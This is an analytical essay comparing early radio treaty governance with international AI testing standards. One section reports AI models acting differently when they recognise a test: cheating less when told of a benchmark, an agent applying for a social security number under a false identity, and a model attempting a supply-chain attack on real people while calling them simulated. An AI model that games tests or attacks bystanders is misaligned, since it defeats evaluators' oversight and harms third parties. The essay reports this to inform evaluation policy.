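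The choice of test affected scores most, because Cybench was far harder for both models. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. A larger token budget didn't help much either. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly wasting them, so doubling the budget hardly raised its score.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only Model E, which did worse at high values. Seah and colleagues suspect this is because Model F had two other settings that limited its randomness. If so, two laboratories could both report a temperature of 1.0 but have tested under different conditions. A standard would need to fix all the settings that interact, or at least require evaluators to publish them.

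Results also varied between attempts at the same task. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. A laboratory that tried each task once could therefore get a noticeably different score the next day. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but ten attempts were hardly better than five. This finding is useful to any government paying for the tests, although it comes from only two models and two sets of tasks.

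### When a model recognises the test

A spark transmitter's decrement depended on its circuits, which an inspector's presence did not change. A dishonest operator could show the inspector one adjustment and use another at sea, but any station in range could then measure the wave. An AI model's behaviour, however, depends on its input, which includes the test. If the model acts more carefully when a task looks like a test, the result will be too favourable even if the evaluator has followed the protocol.

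Monitoring a model in use could catch some of the bad behaviour that such a test misses. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring is becoming more difficult. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make agents easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In separate work on sabotage, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

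A model can tell a test from real use without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own figure for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the change in behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural tests. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

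*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The environment tempted the model to cheat on its task. In some runs, the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and in 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment. But the method is simple enough for any institute to copy, and laboratories could compare the gap between the two rates, which was 27 points for the newer model and 4 for the older.

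A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. In the Network's third exercise, one agent applied for a US social security number under an invented identity, while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly. The testers counted at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed to recognise the simulation. In those runs the score might have been too harsh, since the agent might have refused if the application had seemed real.

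*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at UK AISI in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. When the investigators recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, giving invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models.

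Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If an agent keeps its employer's secrets in every run, the testers still need evidence that it did not recognise the test. Reading its reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

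## Permanent technical bodies and the pace of revision

Governments wrote the radio treaty in 1906 and revised it in 1912 and 1927. Two bodies worked between conferences, though neither could give governments orders. An office in Berne kept the records the rules depended on, and from 1927 a committee of experts studied technical questions in advance so that the next conference could settle them faster.

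### The bureau in Berne

A telegraph conference created the bureau in 1868, according to the entry *International Bureau of the Telegraphic Union* in LONSEA, a database of international organisations. Article 13 of the 1906 treaty, as printed by the US Department of the Navy, gave it similar duties for radio. It collected and published information about stations, handled governments' proposals for changing the rules, and announced the changes they adopted.

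Most of this work was clerical. The Bureau international de l'Union télégraphique's *Convention radiotélégraphique internationale* (1928) records that, after the 1927 conference, the delegates asked the bureau to renumber the articles, give each one a title and correct the cross-references. But radio took up a growing share of the bureau's money. According to LONSEA, it accounted for 47 per cent of the bureau's spending in 1927 and 64 per cent of its budget for 1928.

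The bureau's list of stations also became more valuable as the airwaves filled up. The 1927 rules, printed in ITU's *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1928), required governments to choose frequencies for new stations that would, as far as possible, avoid interfering with international services already on file in Berne. A government planning a very-long-wave station that might cause interference over a wide area had to notify the bureau four months before construction so that others could object.

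Gorman writes in *International Radiotelegraph Conference* that this reporting informally gave the first user of a frequency a vested right to it. The bureau could not award frequencies, but governments had good reason to keep its list up to date. The system also favoured countries that had built stations early, and developing countries challenged it after 1945.

### The Allied draft of 1919

Technical advances during the First World War made much of the 1912 treaty out of date. Engineers greatly improved the vacuum valve, which can produce a continuous wave instead of the fading bursts of a spark transmitter. A continuous wave causes less interference and can carry speech.

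American, French, British and Italian experts met in Paris and completed a draft of new radio rules on 25 August 1919. John's *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* describes the draft as narrowly technical because it avoided the question of whether companies or governments should control radio.

A much more ambitious plan followed in October 1920, when the same four countries and Japan met in Washington to design a single union for telegraphs, telephones, cables and radio. Their draft included a technical committee to advise on radio, according to a post on the technology site CircleID. The organisers had left out the American companies. In May 1921, company executives confronted Walter Rogers, an American delegate and leading supporter of the plan, in New York. John J. Carty of American Telephone & Telegraph complained that the conference had not included company experts. A lawyer for the Radio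 Corporation of America objected that the treaty seemed to assume government ownership. The suspicion was reasonable, since Rogers did want governments to own radio stations.

The union never came into being. CircleID attributes this to Warren Harding, who became president in March 1921. John gives more weight to the companies' opposition and notes that Harding, a former newspaper editor, had welcomed the low cable rates that Rogers promised, so Harding is unlikely to have been solely responsible.

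According to CircleID, the 1927 conference used this earlier work as its basis, but Stewart (1928), in *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington*, says that the delegates started from the London treaty of 1912. Stewart was a technical adviser to the American delegation and is the better witness on procedure. The Allied drafts probably influenced the conference through the proposals that governments brought with them.

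### Washington, 1927

The conference ran from 4 October to 25 November 1927, and Herbert Hoover, the US commerce secretary, presided. Delegates signed the main treaty for 78 governments, a count that includes many colonies. In *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington, 1927*, Terrelle (1928) counts nearly 300 government delegates and about 75 representatives of companies and other organisations. John explains that companies could send representatives to international communications conferences but could not vote.

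One major power, the Soviet Union, was missing. Its government protested against being excluded and blamed the United States, according to *Radio Conference* (1927), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper.

The earlier conferences had dealt only with radio at sea, but this one covered every service. Its main achievement was a table that divided frequencies by use. For example, it gave 285–315 kilohertz to radio beacons, 550–1,300 mainly to broadcasting and 7,000–7,300 to amateurs. It kept 500 kilohertz, the old 600-metre wave, for calling and distress.

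The 1906 rules set aside two wavelengths for public traffic with ships, and the 1927 conference extended that method to other services. John writes that governments had previously divided the spectrum by political jurisdiction, which is too strong for ship radio. Gorman argues that dividing the airwaves by country was not feasible, because private companies ran radio in North America while the state controlled it in much of the rest of the world. Under a division by service, a shipping frequency had the same purpose whoever owned the station.

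Governments could still assign any frequency to a station as long as it did not interfere with another country's service. They had to follow the distribution rules only for stations that seemed capable of causing serious international interference.

### Rules that tightened on their own

Some of the 1927 rules could change without another conference because the delegates had written the later changes into them. The clearest case was the phase-out of spark transmitters. Land stations could not install new ones once the rules took effect, and had to stop using existing ones by 1 January 1935. The ban would extend to ships and aircraft on 1 January 1940, except for sets using less than 300 watts. Owners had up to twelve years to replace expensive equipment.

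Other rules changed with the technology. A station had to keep to its frequency as exactly as technical development allowed. Each government decided how far its stations could stray from their frequencies, and had to do its utmost to reduce this tolerance over time. Such a rule goes out of date more slowly than a fixed number, but it is harder to enforce, because a government with poor equipment can always say it is doing its best.

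### Why the CCIR could only advise

Telephone engineers already had a committee that met between conferences. *The first five years of the International Advisory Committee* (Valensi, 1929) describes the committee's first meeting, in Paris in April 1924, where 19 telephone administrations met to work through a prepared list of questions. In Washington, supporters of a similar body for radio proposed what became the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR).

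The conference's technical committee approved the idea by 24 votes to 4, with the United States, Canada, India and Romania opposed. *Radio Services* (Sun, Auckland, 1927) reports that the Americans were believed to fear it was a first step towards merging radio with the telegraph convention, which they had never signed.

Yet Stewart (1931), in *The International Technical Consulting Committee on Radio Communication*, says the conference was closely divided on the question. Only 28 delegations had taken part in the committee vote, so opinion in the full conference may have been more even. Stewart also worked for the US State Department and might have overstated his own side's strength. He adds that the opponents got the text drafted to limit the new body's powers far more than its supporters wanted.

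The CCIR could study questions and issue opinions, but it could not change a rule, and it had no permanent staff. According to LONSEA's *International Advisory Committee on Wireless Communications*, the host government organised each meeting, the members elected new officers when they arrived, and officials from the Berne bureau helped as secretaries. At its first meeting, in The Hague in 1929, the CCIR declared that its rules made permanent study groups neither necessary nor possible.

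Even so, the committee issued 29 opinions in The Hague and another 21 in Copenhagen in 1931, in time for the next treaty conference, in Madrid in 1932. For each unsettled question, one country coordinated the research and others contributed. The Copenhagen meeting left 14 questions for further research, and the United States agreed to work on all of them but to coordinate none.

The merger that the Americans may have feared took place in Madrid, where governments combined the telegraph and radio conventions and created today's ITU. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the CCIR caused it. By then the United States was willing to join. John describes a concession that gave companies a more active part in writing technical standards, which was close to what Carty had asked for in 1921.

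### The rules the United States declined

In most countries at the conference, the government ran the communications service and could sign rules on how to manage it. The American government did not want to sign such rules on behalf of private companies. It proposed separate "Management Regulations", which the operators, whether companies or government departments, would sign themselves.

The conference found a simpler solution, which was to split the rules into two sets. All 78 governments signed the General Regulations, which covered interference, frequencies and communication with ships and aircraft. The United States, Canada and Honduras did not sign the Supplementary Regulations, which contained the management rules. The American delegation also stated for the record that references to the Supplementary Regulations elsewhere in the treaty would not bind the United States.

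This concession was small, since the Supplementary Regulations fill only 14 pages in the British edition, while the General Regulations and their appendices fill 117. It was also safer than the optional text of 1906, which let Britain avoid one of the most important duties. An AI agreement could similarly put rules on how a developer organises its safety staff in a part that governments may decline.

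### The measuring station in Brussels

European broadcasters could not wait for the 1927 conference. Broadcasting had spread from 1920, and *Technology-dependent commons* (Wormbs, 2011) explains that the 1912 treaty was of little use to broadcasters, although it required stations not to interfere with each other. New stations chose wavelengths that seemed free, mostly between 300 and 500 metres, and soon drowned each other out. In April 1925, broadcasting companies from ten countries founded the International Broadcasting Union in Geneva.

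The union's first frequency plan, of 1926, required sacrifices. Britain had 20 stations in the affected band, each with its own frequency, but the American magazine Radio Broadcast reported that the plan left the country only nine exclusive wavelengths. Other stations had to share wavelengths, some with one other station and some with as many as nine.

Sharing works only if the stations keep very close to the same frequency. When two signals differ slightly, a receiver that picks up both produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. If one station transmits on 1,000 kilohertz and another on 1,001, a listener between them hears a whistle at 1,000 hertz.

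The union's engineers therefore designed a wavemeter for the stations that was accurate to one or two parts in 10,000 (Braillard and Divoire, 1929, *Measurement of Wavelengths of Broadcasting Stations*). At 1,000 kilohertz, this is an error of 100 to 200 hertz. The wavemeter reduced the problem, but two stations could still be up to 400 hertz apart if their errors went in opposite directions.

By 1927 someone clearly also had to check the stations from a distance, so the union set up a centre in Brussels that measured transmitters across Europe. According to Inventing Europe's *The IBU monitoring station in Brussels*, the centre made about 400,000 measurements in five years, or some 220 a day, and its staff turned them into monthly graphs. Eighty stations were using the union's wavemeters by 1932.

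Brussels measured every station with the same equipment, which avoided the uneven scoring of the Network's joint tests. It also needed no permission, because it could pick up the signals from where it was. An AI institute could similarly put the same questions to every publicly available model each month and chart the answers. A sudden change might reveal that a developer had altered a model since its formal test.

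Wormbs compares the broadcasters' arrangement with the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. One principle is that monitors should be the resource's users or accountable to them. The Brussels centre fits this well, because a straying station mostly harmed other broadcasters and their listeners. AI developers who monitored each other would have less reason to be strict, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

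Engineers drew up the plan, but it was not purely technical. *Europe – On Air* (Lommers, 2012) records that British radio manufacturers complained in 1945 that politics had heavily influenced the pre-war system. Governments also became more involved. *Who owns the airwaves?* (Lommers) describes how the telegraph union gradually built the broadcasters' work into official frequency plans. The broadcasters' private body had acted first, and governments later gave its results more authority.

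### How often governments revised the rules

Six years passed between the first radio treaty and the second, and fifteen between the second and the third. During those fifteen years, broadcasting grew from almost nothing to a mass medium. The First World War explains part of the delay, but the 1927 conference came nine years after the armistice.

Later conferences were more regular. The United Nations lists conferences in 1932, 1938 and 1947. According to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), the ITU held a world radio conference in 2023 and will hold another in 2027. After a century of practice, governments still take about four years to revise the radio rules.

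This pace suits radio fairly well. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on communications history, Tworek and Müller argue that technical standards in this field last because networks are hard to change once built. A ship's radio set might work for ten years, and its owner would object if a conference made it illegal after two. An AI test has no such installed equipment to protect, and it becomes less useful as models improve or learn its questions.

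### The Network and its American draft

The Network, which published the 2026 testing guide, is the nearest counterpart to the CCIR. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates its work.

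Like the CCIR, the Network is advisory, and it divides open questions among its members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three recent papers. Singapore wrote on testing whole products, Canada on what evaluators should publish, and France on what to do first when time and money are short. France advises evaluators to ask which results would change a decision, then begin with quick tests that show whether a longer study is worthwhile.

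The American member, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, which developed the portable decremeter. CAISI hosted the Network's San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the resulting consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated tests. The Network's guide builds on that draft, which gave the United States an advantage similar to the one Germany gained from its draft in Berlin.

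The American aims are openly political. NIST says CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The last phrase would make it awkward to invite China, which is not a member. A standard developed without China could still be technically sound, but it would not cover Chinese developers, and Chinese officials could easily dismiss it as an American project.

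### Which countries should write the standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three possible groups. The first is the 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 agreement on AI. The second is either those signatories plus China, or the United States and China alone. The third is the membership of SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by two private standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

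| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary |

The Network has nearly the same members as the first group, except that it includes Kenya, and Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. It has not yet tried to set safety thresholds.

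SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing countries in August 2024, and had published 31 standards. National standards bodies send the delegates, and Fort thinks most of these bodies know less about AI than the safety institutes do. The committee usually revises a standard every five years, although it can start earlier. Most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall, which is an obstacle for small evaluators.

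Fort considers the ITU a less promising place for AI standards than ISO and the IEC, because critics say its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals. Some large American companies have stopped taking part in the ITU. Although it inherited the radio rules, the ITU may therefore be the wrong organisation for AI tests.

Fort suggests using the three groups together, with the institutes writing standards first and passing them to SC 42 later. This seems sensible, provided the institutes keep updating their own version. Otherwise a test could be obsolete by the time it became an international standard.

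### One institution or many

The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 proposed exploring a new international institution for frontier AI. It might set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models reach agreed levels of ability. There is a good case for an institution like this, because the Network has no authority to settle a dispute between two members, and a small country's institute is unlikely to get early access to a model if it asks alone.

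In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) wants to strengthen many institutes and connect them. Separate organisations handle the internet's technical standards, addresses and names, with no single body in charge. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, security teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they gained a forum for sharing what they learned. Komaitis adds that an evaluator in Nairobi may notice risks in local languages or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

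The comparison is weakest on access, because a security team could examine an attack on its own machines without a developer's permission. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and calls for controlled access to models and for accreditation to show that an institute can handle them securely. Someone would have to grant that accreditation, so even a distributed system needs some central decisions.

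In radio, national governments kept control of the inspectors and laboratories, and a small office in Berne maintained the list of stations. An AI secretariat of similar size could record which version of a model each institute tested, circulate incident reports and keep the current edition of each test, all without access to any company's model. A central laboratory would probably meet the same distrust as in 1906, and would be worth creating mainly if developers gave it access that they refused to national institutes.

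### How long a test lasts

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, and many developers used it to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

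The test was discredited about 18 months after its release. If a treaty had named it on the day of its release and allowed changes only every five years, governments would have relied on a discredited test for 42 of the 60 months. If revisions had been 15 years apart, like the second and third radio treaties, they would have relied on it for 162 of the 180 months.

Institutes should therefore check every required test at least twice a year. With checks every six months, a test that fails at a random time stays in use for another three months on average, and six at most. Institutes should also be able to withdraw a test immediately if its questions leak. One benchmark is weak evidence for an exact interval, and some tests will last much longer, but an unnecessary check does much less harm than a false assurance of safety.

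The checks need to cover errors as well as tests that have become too easy. The faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified had presumably been there from the start, and harder questions would not have fixed it. Guidance on methods, such as the number of attempts, could change once a year, which is realistic given that the Network took about seven months to get from its San Diego meeting to its first guide. Governments could review the basic duties every four or five years, as they do in radio.

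Replacement tests have to be ready before the old ones fail, since writing a good one can take months. Institutes should also run both versions on the same models for a short time. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 55% on the new one, the difference comes from the tests, and nobody should report it as a sudden loss of ability. Owners of spark transmitters needed years of notice, but a developer whose model is already being tested may need only a few weeks.

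## Why states kept the rules, and the military exception

The Berlin treaty set no penalty for a government that broke it, and a government accused of a breach could decline arbitration. Its members still renewed the treaty in 1912 and widened the duty to exchange messages. They would hardly have done this if breaches had been common. This evidence is only indirect, though, because a coastal station that ignored a foreign ship might have left no record.

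### What a rule-breaker lost

A station that broke the rules usually lost something immediately. A coastal station that refused a ten-word message gave up as much as six francs. A station that transmitted over its neighbours risked spoiling its own messages too, and every operator in range heard the interference. They could not always tell who was responsible, as the 1903 yacht race showed, but a station that wanted a reply had to identify itself.

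Staying out of the treaty also put a state at a disadvantage. Article 14, in the text printed by the US Department of the Navy, let each member set its own terms for messages to or from stations outside the treaty. A member's coastal station could refuse to transmit a message to a non-member's ship, even if the telegraph office on land had already accepted it.

This was much milder than the boycott of private companies that the conference had rejected. A member that accepted an outsider's message had to charge the ordinary rate, so it could not punish outsiders with higher prices. Members also had to answer distress calls from ships outside the treaty.

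The United States was the most important country affected. In 1911 Lieutenant Commander Todd complained that foreigners took American messages only out of courtesy, which was the country's position under Article 14. His complaint implies that they were still taking the messages. The possibility of refusal worried the Navy, or at least gave it a useful argument for ratification, but losing the invitation to the London conference seems to have moved the Senate more.

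### Two states choosing a wavelength

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why some rules need little policing. In an invented example, two neighbouring states each choose a wavelength for calls between ships and shore. State A's sets work best on 300 metres and State B's on 600, so each would prefer the other to adopt its wavelength. If they choose differently, neither state's ships can call the other's stations. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

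| | B chooses 300 metres | B chooses 600 metres |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 300 metres | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses 600 metres | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both states have settled on 600 metres. State A would have preferred 300, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0, so it will keep the rule even if nobody inspects its stations.

Reaching the agreement is harder than keeping it. If A thinks B will choose 600 metres with probability p, A expects a payoff of 2p from choosing 600 and 3(1 − p) from choosing 300. A does better by giving way and choosing 600 only if p is above 0.6. Both governments could hold out and get nothing. A conference helps because delegates can announce one choice and a date for everyone to adopt it.

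This describes the shared wavelengths well, but it fits the duty to exchange messages less well, because the Marconi Company gained from refusing. Even some technical rules were tempting to break. An operator who used more than the permitted kilowatt might get a message through by interfering with his neighbours' signals, and would lose nothing unless they did the same.

### How power decides between standards

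The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that research on international agreements had paid too much attention to information and monitoring and too little to power. His argument uses the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no state can do better without making another worse off. In the wavelength table, agreement on 300 metres and agreement on 600 metres both lie on this frontier. Krasner held that states' relative bargaining power mostly determines which point they reach.

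A small change to the table shows how this can happen. Suppose A has so many ships and stations of its own that it gets 2.5 even when the two states choose different wavelengths. A will never accept 600 metres, which would give it only 2. B still gets nothing when they differ, so it has to accept 300 metres. Britain's position in 1903 was somewhat like A's, because a British company, Marconi, had the largest network. Germany's majority in 1906 weakened that position, because Marconi's customers also wanted to reach stations on the coasts of the states in that majority.

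Krasner classifies the allocation of the radio spectrum before the 1970s as a pure coordination problem that caused little conflict. That is fair for the choice between 300 and 600 metres but much too simple for the dispute over intercommunication, in which governments disagreed about who should profit from the stations.

He also describes cases in which states disagree about basic principles and one side is far stronger. No agreement forms, and the stronger side does what it wants. His examples are radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from a distance, for instance by satellite). If he is right, a country with a commanding lead in AI would have little reason to accept a testing standard it had not written.

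### Why a government might cut its tests

Safety testing creates a different problem. In another invented example, two rival countries each decide whether their AI developers must complete a full set of tests or may cut testing short to release models sooner.

| | B tests fully | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts its tests | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by cutting its tests and 3 by keeping them. If B cuts its tests, A gets 2 by cutting its own and 1 by keeping them. Whatever B does, A gets more by cutting its tests, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise does not solve it, because each side still gains by breaking the promise.

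The threat of retaliation can help deter cheating if the other side can discover it. Suppose the two countries expect to release ten models each, and B will cut its own tests once it discovers A's cheating. A gets 30 in total if both sides test honestly. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after m releases, A gets 4 for each of those releases and 2 for each of the rest, or 20 + 2m in total. A therefore gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than five releases. A radio operator heard interference within seconds, but a foreign government might not learn of a skipped AI test for months, if ever.

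### Gains that both sides can share

The testing table leaves out some benefits, including the time saved when governments accept each other's results. If five governments test a model one after another for 30 days each, the last market opens after 150 days, but all five could open after 30 if they accepted one result. Suppose the time saved is worth 2 extra points to each country when both test fully. Each then gets 5, while a country that cuts its tests when the other doesn't still gets 4, so neither gains by cutting alone.

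However, if both countries cut tests, neither does better by switching, because a country that tests alone still gets only 1. With these numbers, each country should test if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The temptation to cut tests while the other country tests is no longer the main obstacle, but each country still has to trust the other to test.

Mutual recognition of test results would need a check on the testers, because developers gain from passing a test whether or not it is any good. Governments that automatically accepted each other's results might attract developers by offering the quickest and easiest test.

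Countries and developers also bear some of the harm from a rival's accident. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. Suppose that cutting tests adds a 2% chance of an accident in which each side would lose 40 points. A expects to lose 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point it gains by cutting, so it still cuts its tests even though the two sides together expect to lose 1.6. If the chance were 3%, A would expect to lose 1.2 points and would keep testing. The decision therefore depends on how likely each government thinks an accident is, and a government in a hurry has a motive to underestimate that chance.

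Radio and AI testing are therefore more alike than the two tables suggest, since both combine shared gains from following the rules with a temptation to break them. The biggest remaining difference is how soon others discover a breach.

### Closing markets to countries without oversight

To deter cheating, Trager, Harack and colleagues propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that a new International AI Organization certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. National regulators would oversee the companies, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to open them to international inspectors.

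Normally each country would prefer to leave enforcing a costly trade ban to others. The best idea in Trager and colleagues' proposal is that a country should have to write the ban into its own law to keep its certificate. A country that kept trading with an offender would then risk losing access to the other members' markets as well.

The ban would deter a cheater only if the lost trade outweighed the gain from cutting tests. If a few small markets imposed it, the United States and China could easily ignore it, and either could retaliate. The ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods. If a shoe factory used an uncertified model to write its invoices, for example, customs officers would have to decide whether the ban covered its shoes.

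Under the 2023 plan, a global summit would set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. More than three years later, governments have not created the organisation. Some of the tools planned for it exist separately, but they serve different purposes. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes market access depend on what each developer does rather than on how well the developer's home country regulates it.

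The United States already restricts chip sales to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened the limits in mid-November, including those on chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent presented America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A restriction meant to preserve a lead gives China no reason to improve its testing, because better tests would not get it the chips.

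The United States also looks unlikely to support a certifying organisation for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global rules on AI at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### What the navies kept

Article 21 of the radio treaty preserved governments' "entire liberty" over stations outside the public service, especially naval and military ones. Those stations only had to avoid disturbing others as far as possible and answer distress calls. If a naval station also handled public messages, it had to follow the ordinary rules on transmission and charges for those messages.

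Article 7 also let a government install extra devices for "special wireless communication" in ordinary stations, or allow a company to do so, without publishing any details. A liner could therefore carry one set for passengers' telegrams, listed in the international register, and another that only its own country's navy knew how to use.

The treaty's military exceptions were broad but did fairly little to undermine its purpose. A merchant captain did not need to know a warship's codes or the design of its receiver. The warship could harm him by drowning out his signals or ignoring his call for help, and the treaty covered both, although its rule on interference was weak. The naval rivals Britain and Germany could sign because neither had to reveal anything of much military value.

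### What happened in 1914

Article 17 of the treaty's final text applied parts of the 1875 telegraph convention to radio, including a government's right to suspend service indefinitely if it notified the others. A government that closed its stations to foreign messages in August 1914 was therefore not necessarily breaking the treaty.

During the First World War, military and war-related traffic filled every cable and radio station, according to *Beyond the Ionosphere*, a history published by NASA. Germany lost its cables. General Electric and the US Navy pushed Marconi out of the American market and founded the Radio Corporation of America, which by 1923 carried 30 per cent of North Atlantic traffic and half of Pacific traffic. This gave the United States, which in Berlin had opposed a British monopoly, its own national champion.

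The 1912 patent agreement between Marconi and Telefunken stopped operating when the war began. The two companies met again about a year after the fighting ended. By 1921, they and the leading French and American companies could use each other's patents, six years before governments agreed on new general rules in Washington. The companies probably moved faster because they needed one another's inventions to build good equipment, and because four firms can agree more easily than dozens of governments.

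War changes the payoffs. In the wavelength table, neither state wants to end up with nothing, but a state at war may gladly accept that outcome if losing communication hurts its enemy more. Jamming, which had been a nuisance to both sides, then becomes a weapon. The incentives that made radio rules easy to keep in peacetime therefore did little to protect them in war.

### Whether an exception would let out the worst risks

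Governments would almost certainly demand a military exception in an AI treaty. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal because they expect progress on regulating it to be slow. They hope civilian rules will be a testing ground for methods that could later apply to armed forces.

They define the boundary in two ways, however. In one place, civilian AI is everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. Elsewhere, the distinction depends on how the AI is used. If an army rents a company's general-purpose model to help choose targets, the model is civilian under the first definition, because a company built it for general use, but this use of it is military under the second.

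A treaty should use the definition based on who builds the model, because the company would then have to complete the tests before any army used it. But an army might ask for a version without the usual safeguards, and other governments would learn little about that version from tests of the public one.

The comparison with naval radio is weakest on the military exception. The most dangerous things on a warship were its guns, which the radio treaty did not regulate. An AI model may itself be dangerous if it can break into computer systems or help design weapons. A general exception for armed forces would therefore remove some of the most dangerous uses from the treaty, and a developer could try to avoid tests by describing a project as military. The treaty would still cover many risks, including fraud, leaks of private data and accidents with publicly sold models.

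The two duties that navies kept suggest what armed forces could still accept. A government could promise to keep its military models from spreading beyond their intended systems and to warn others at once if one did. It could make both promises without revealing what the models were for.

The United States and China have taken a different approach. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, AsiaOne reports. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then of "major" military actions and operations, which could leave many smaller decisions to machines. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

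Other countries would find this promise very hard to check. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour, glanced at a screen for two seconds or never saw it at all.

### China and the United States

China does not belong to the Network, whose members are writing shared methods for AI testing, so the United States has had to talk to it separately. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Within a week, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

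The two governments announced the agreement in almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese uses "AI". The difference seems to be only in vocabulary, but a testing treaty would need a common definition of the models it covered.

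The talks may also cover testing. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a useful step towards a common standard, but would not oblige either country to run any particular test.

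It makes sense that an incident channel came before shared tests, because reporting incidents is more like the wavelength problem. Suppose a Chinese model escapes its controls and attacks an American power company. Both governments gain if Washington quickly learns that the Chinese government did not order the attack. A government may want to hide an embarrassing failure, but hiding this one would risk retaliation.

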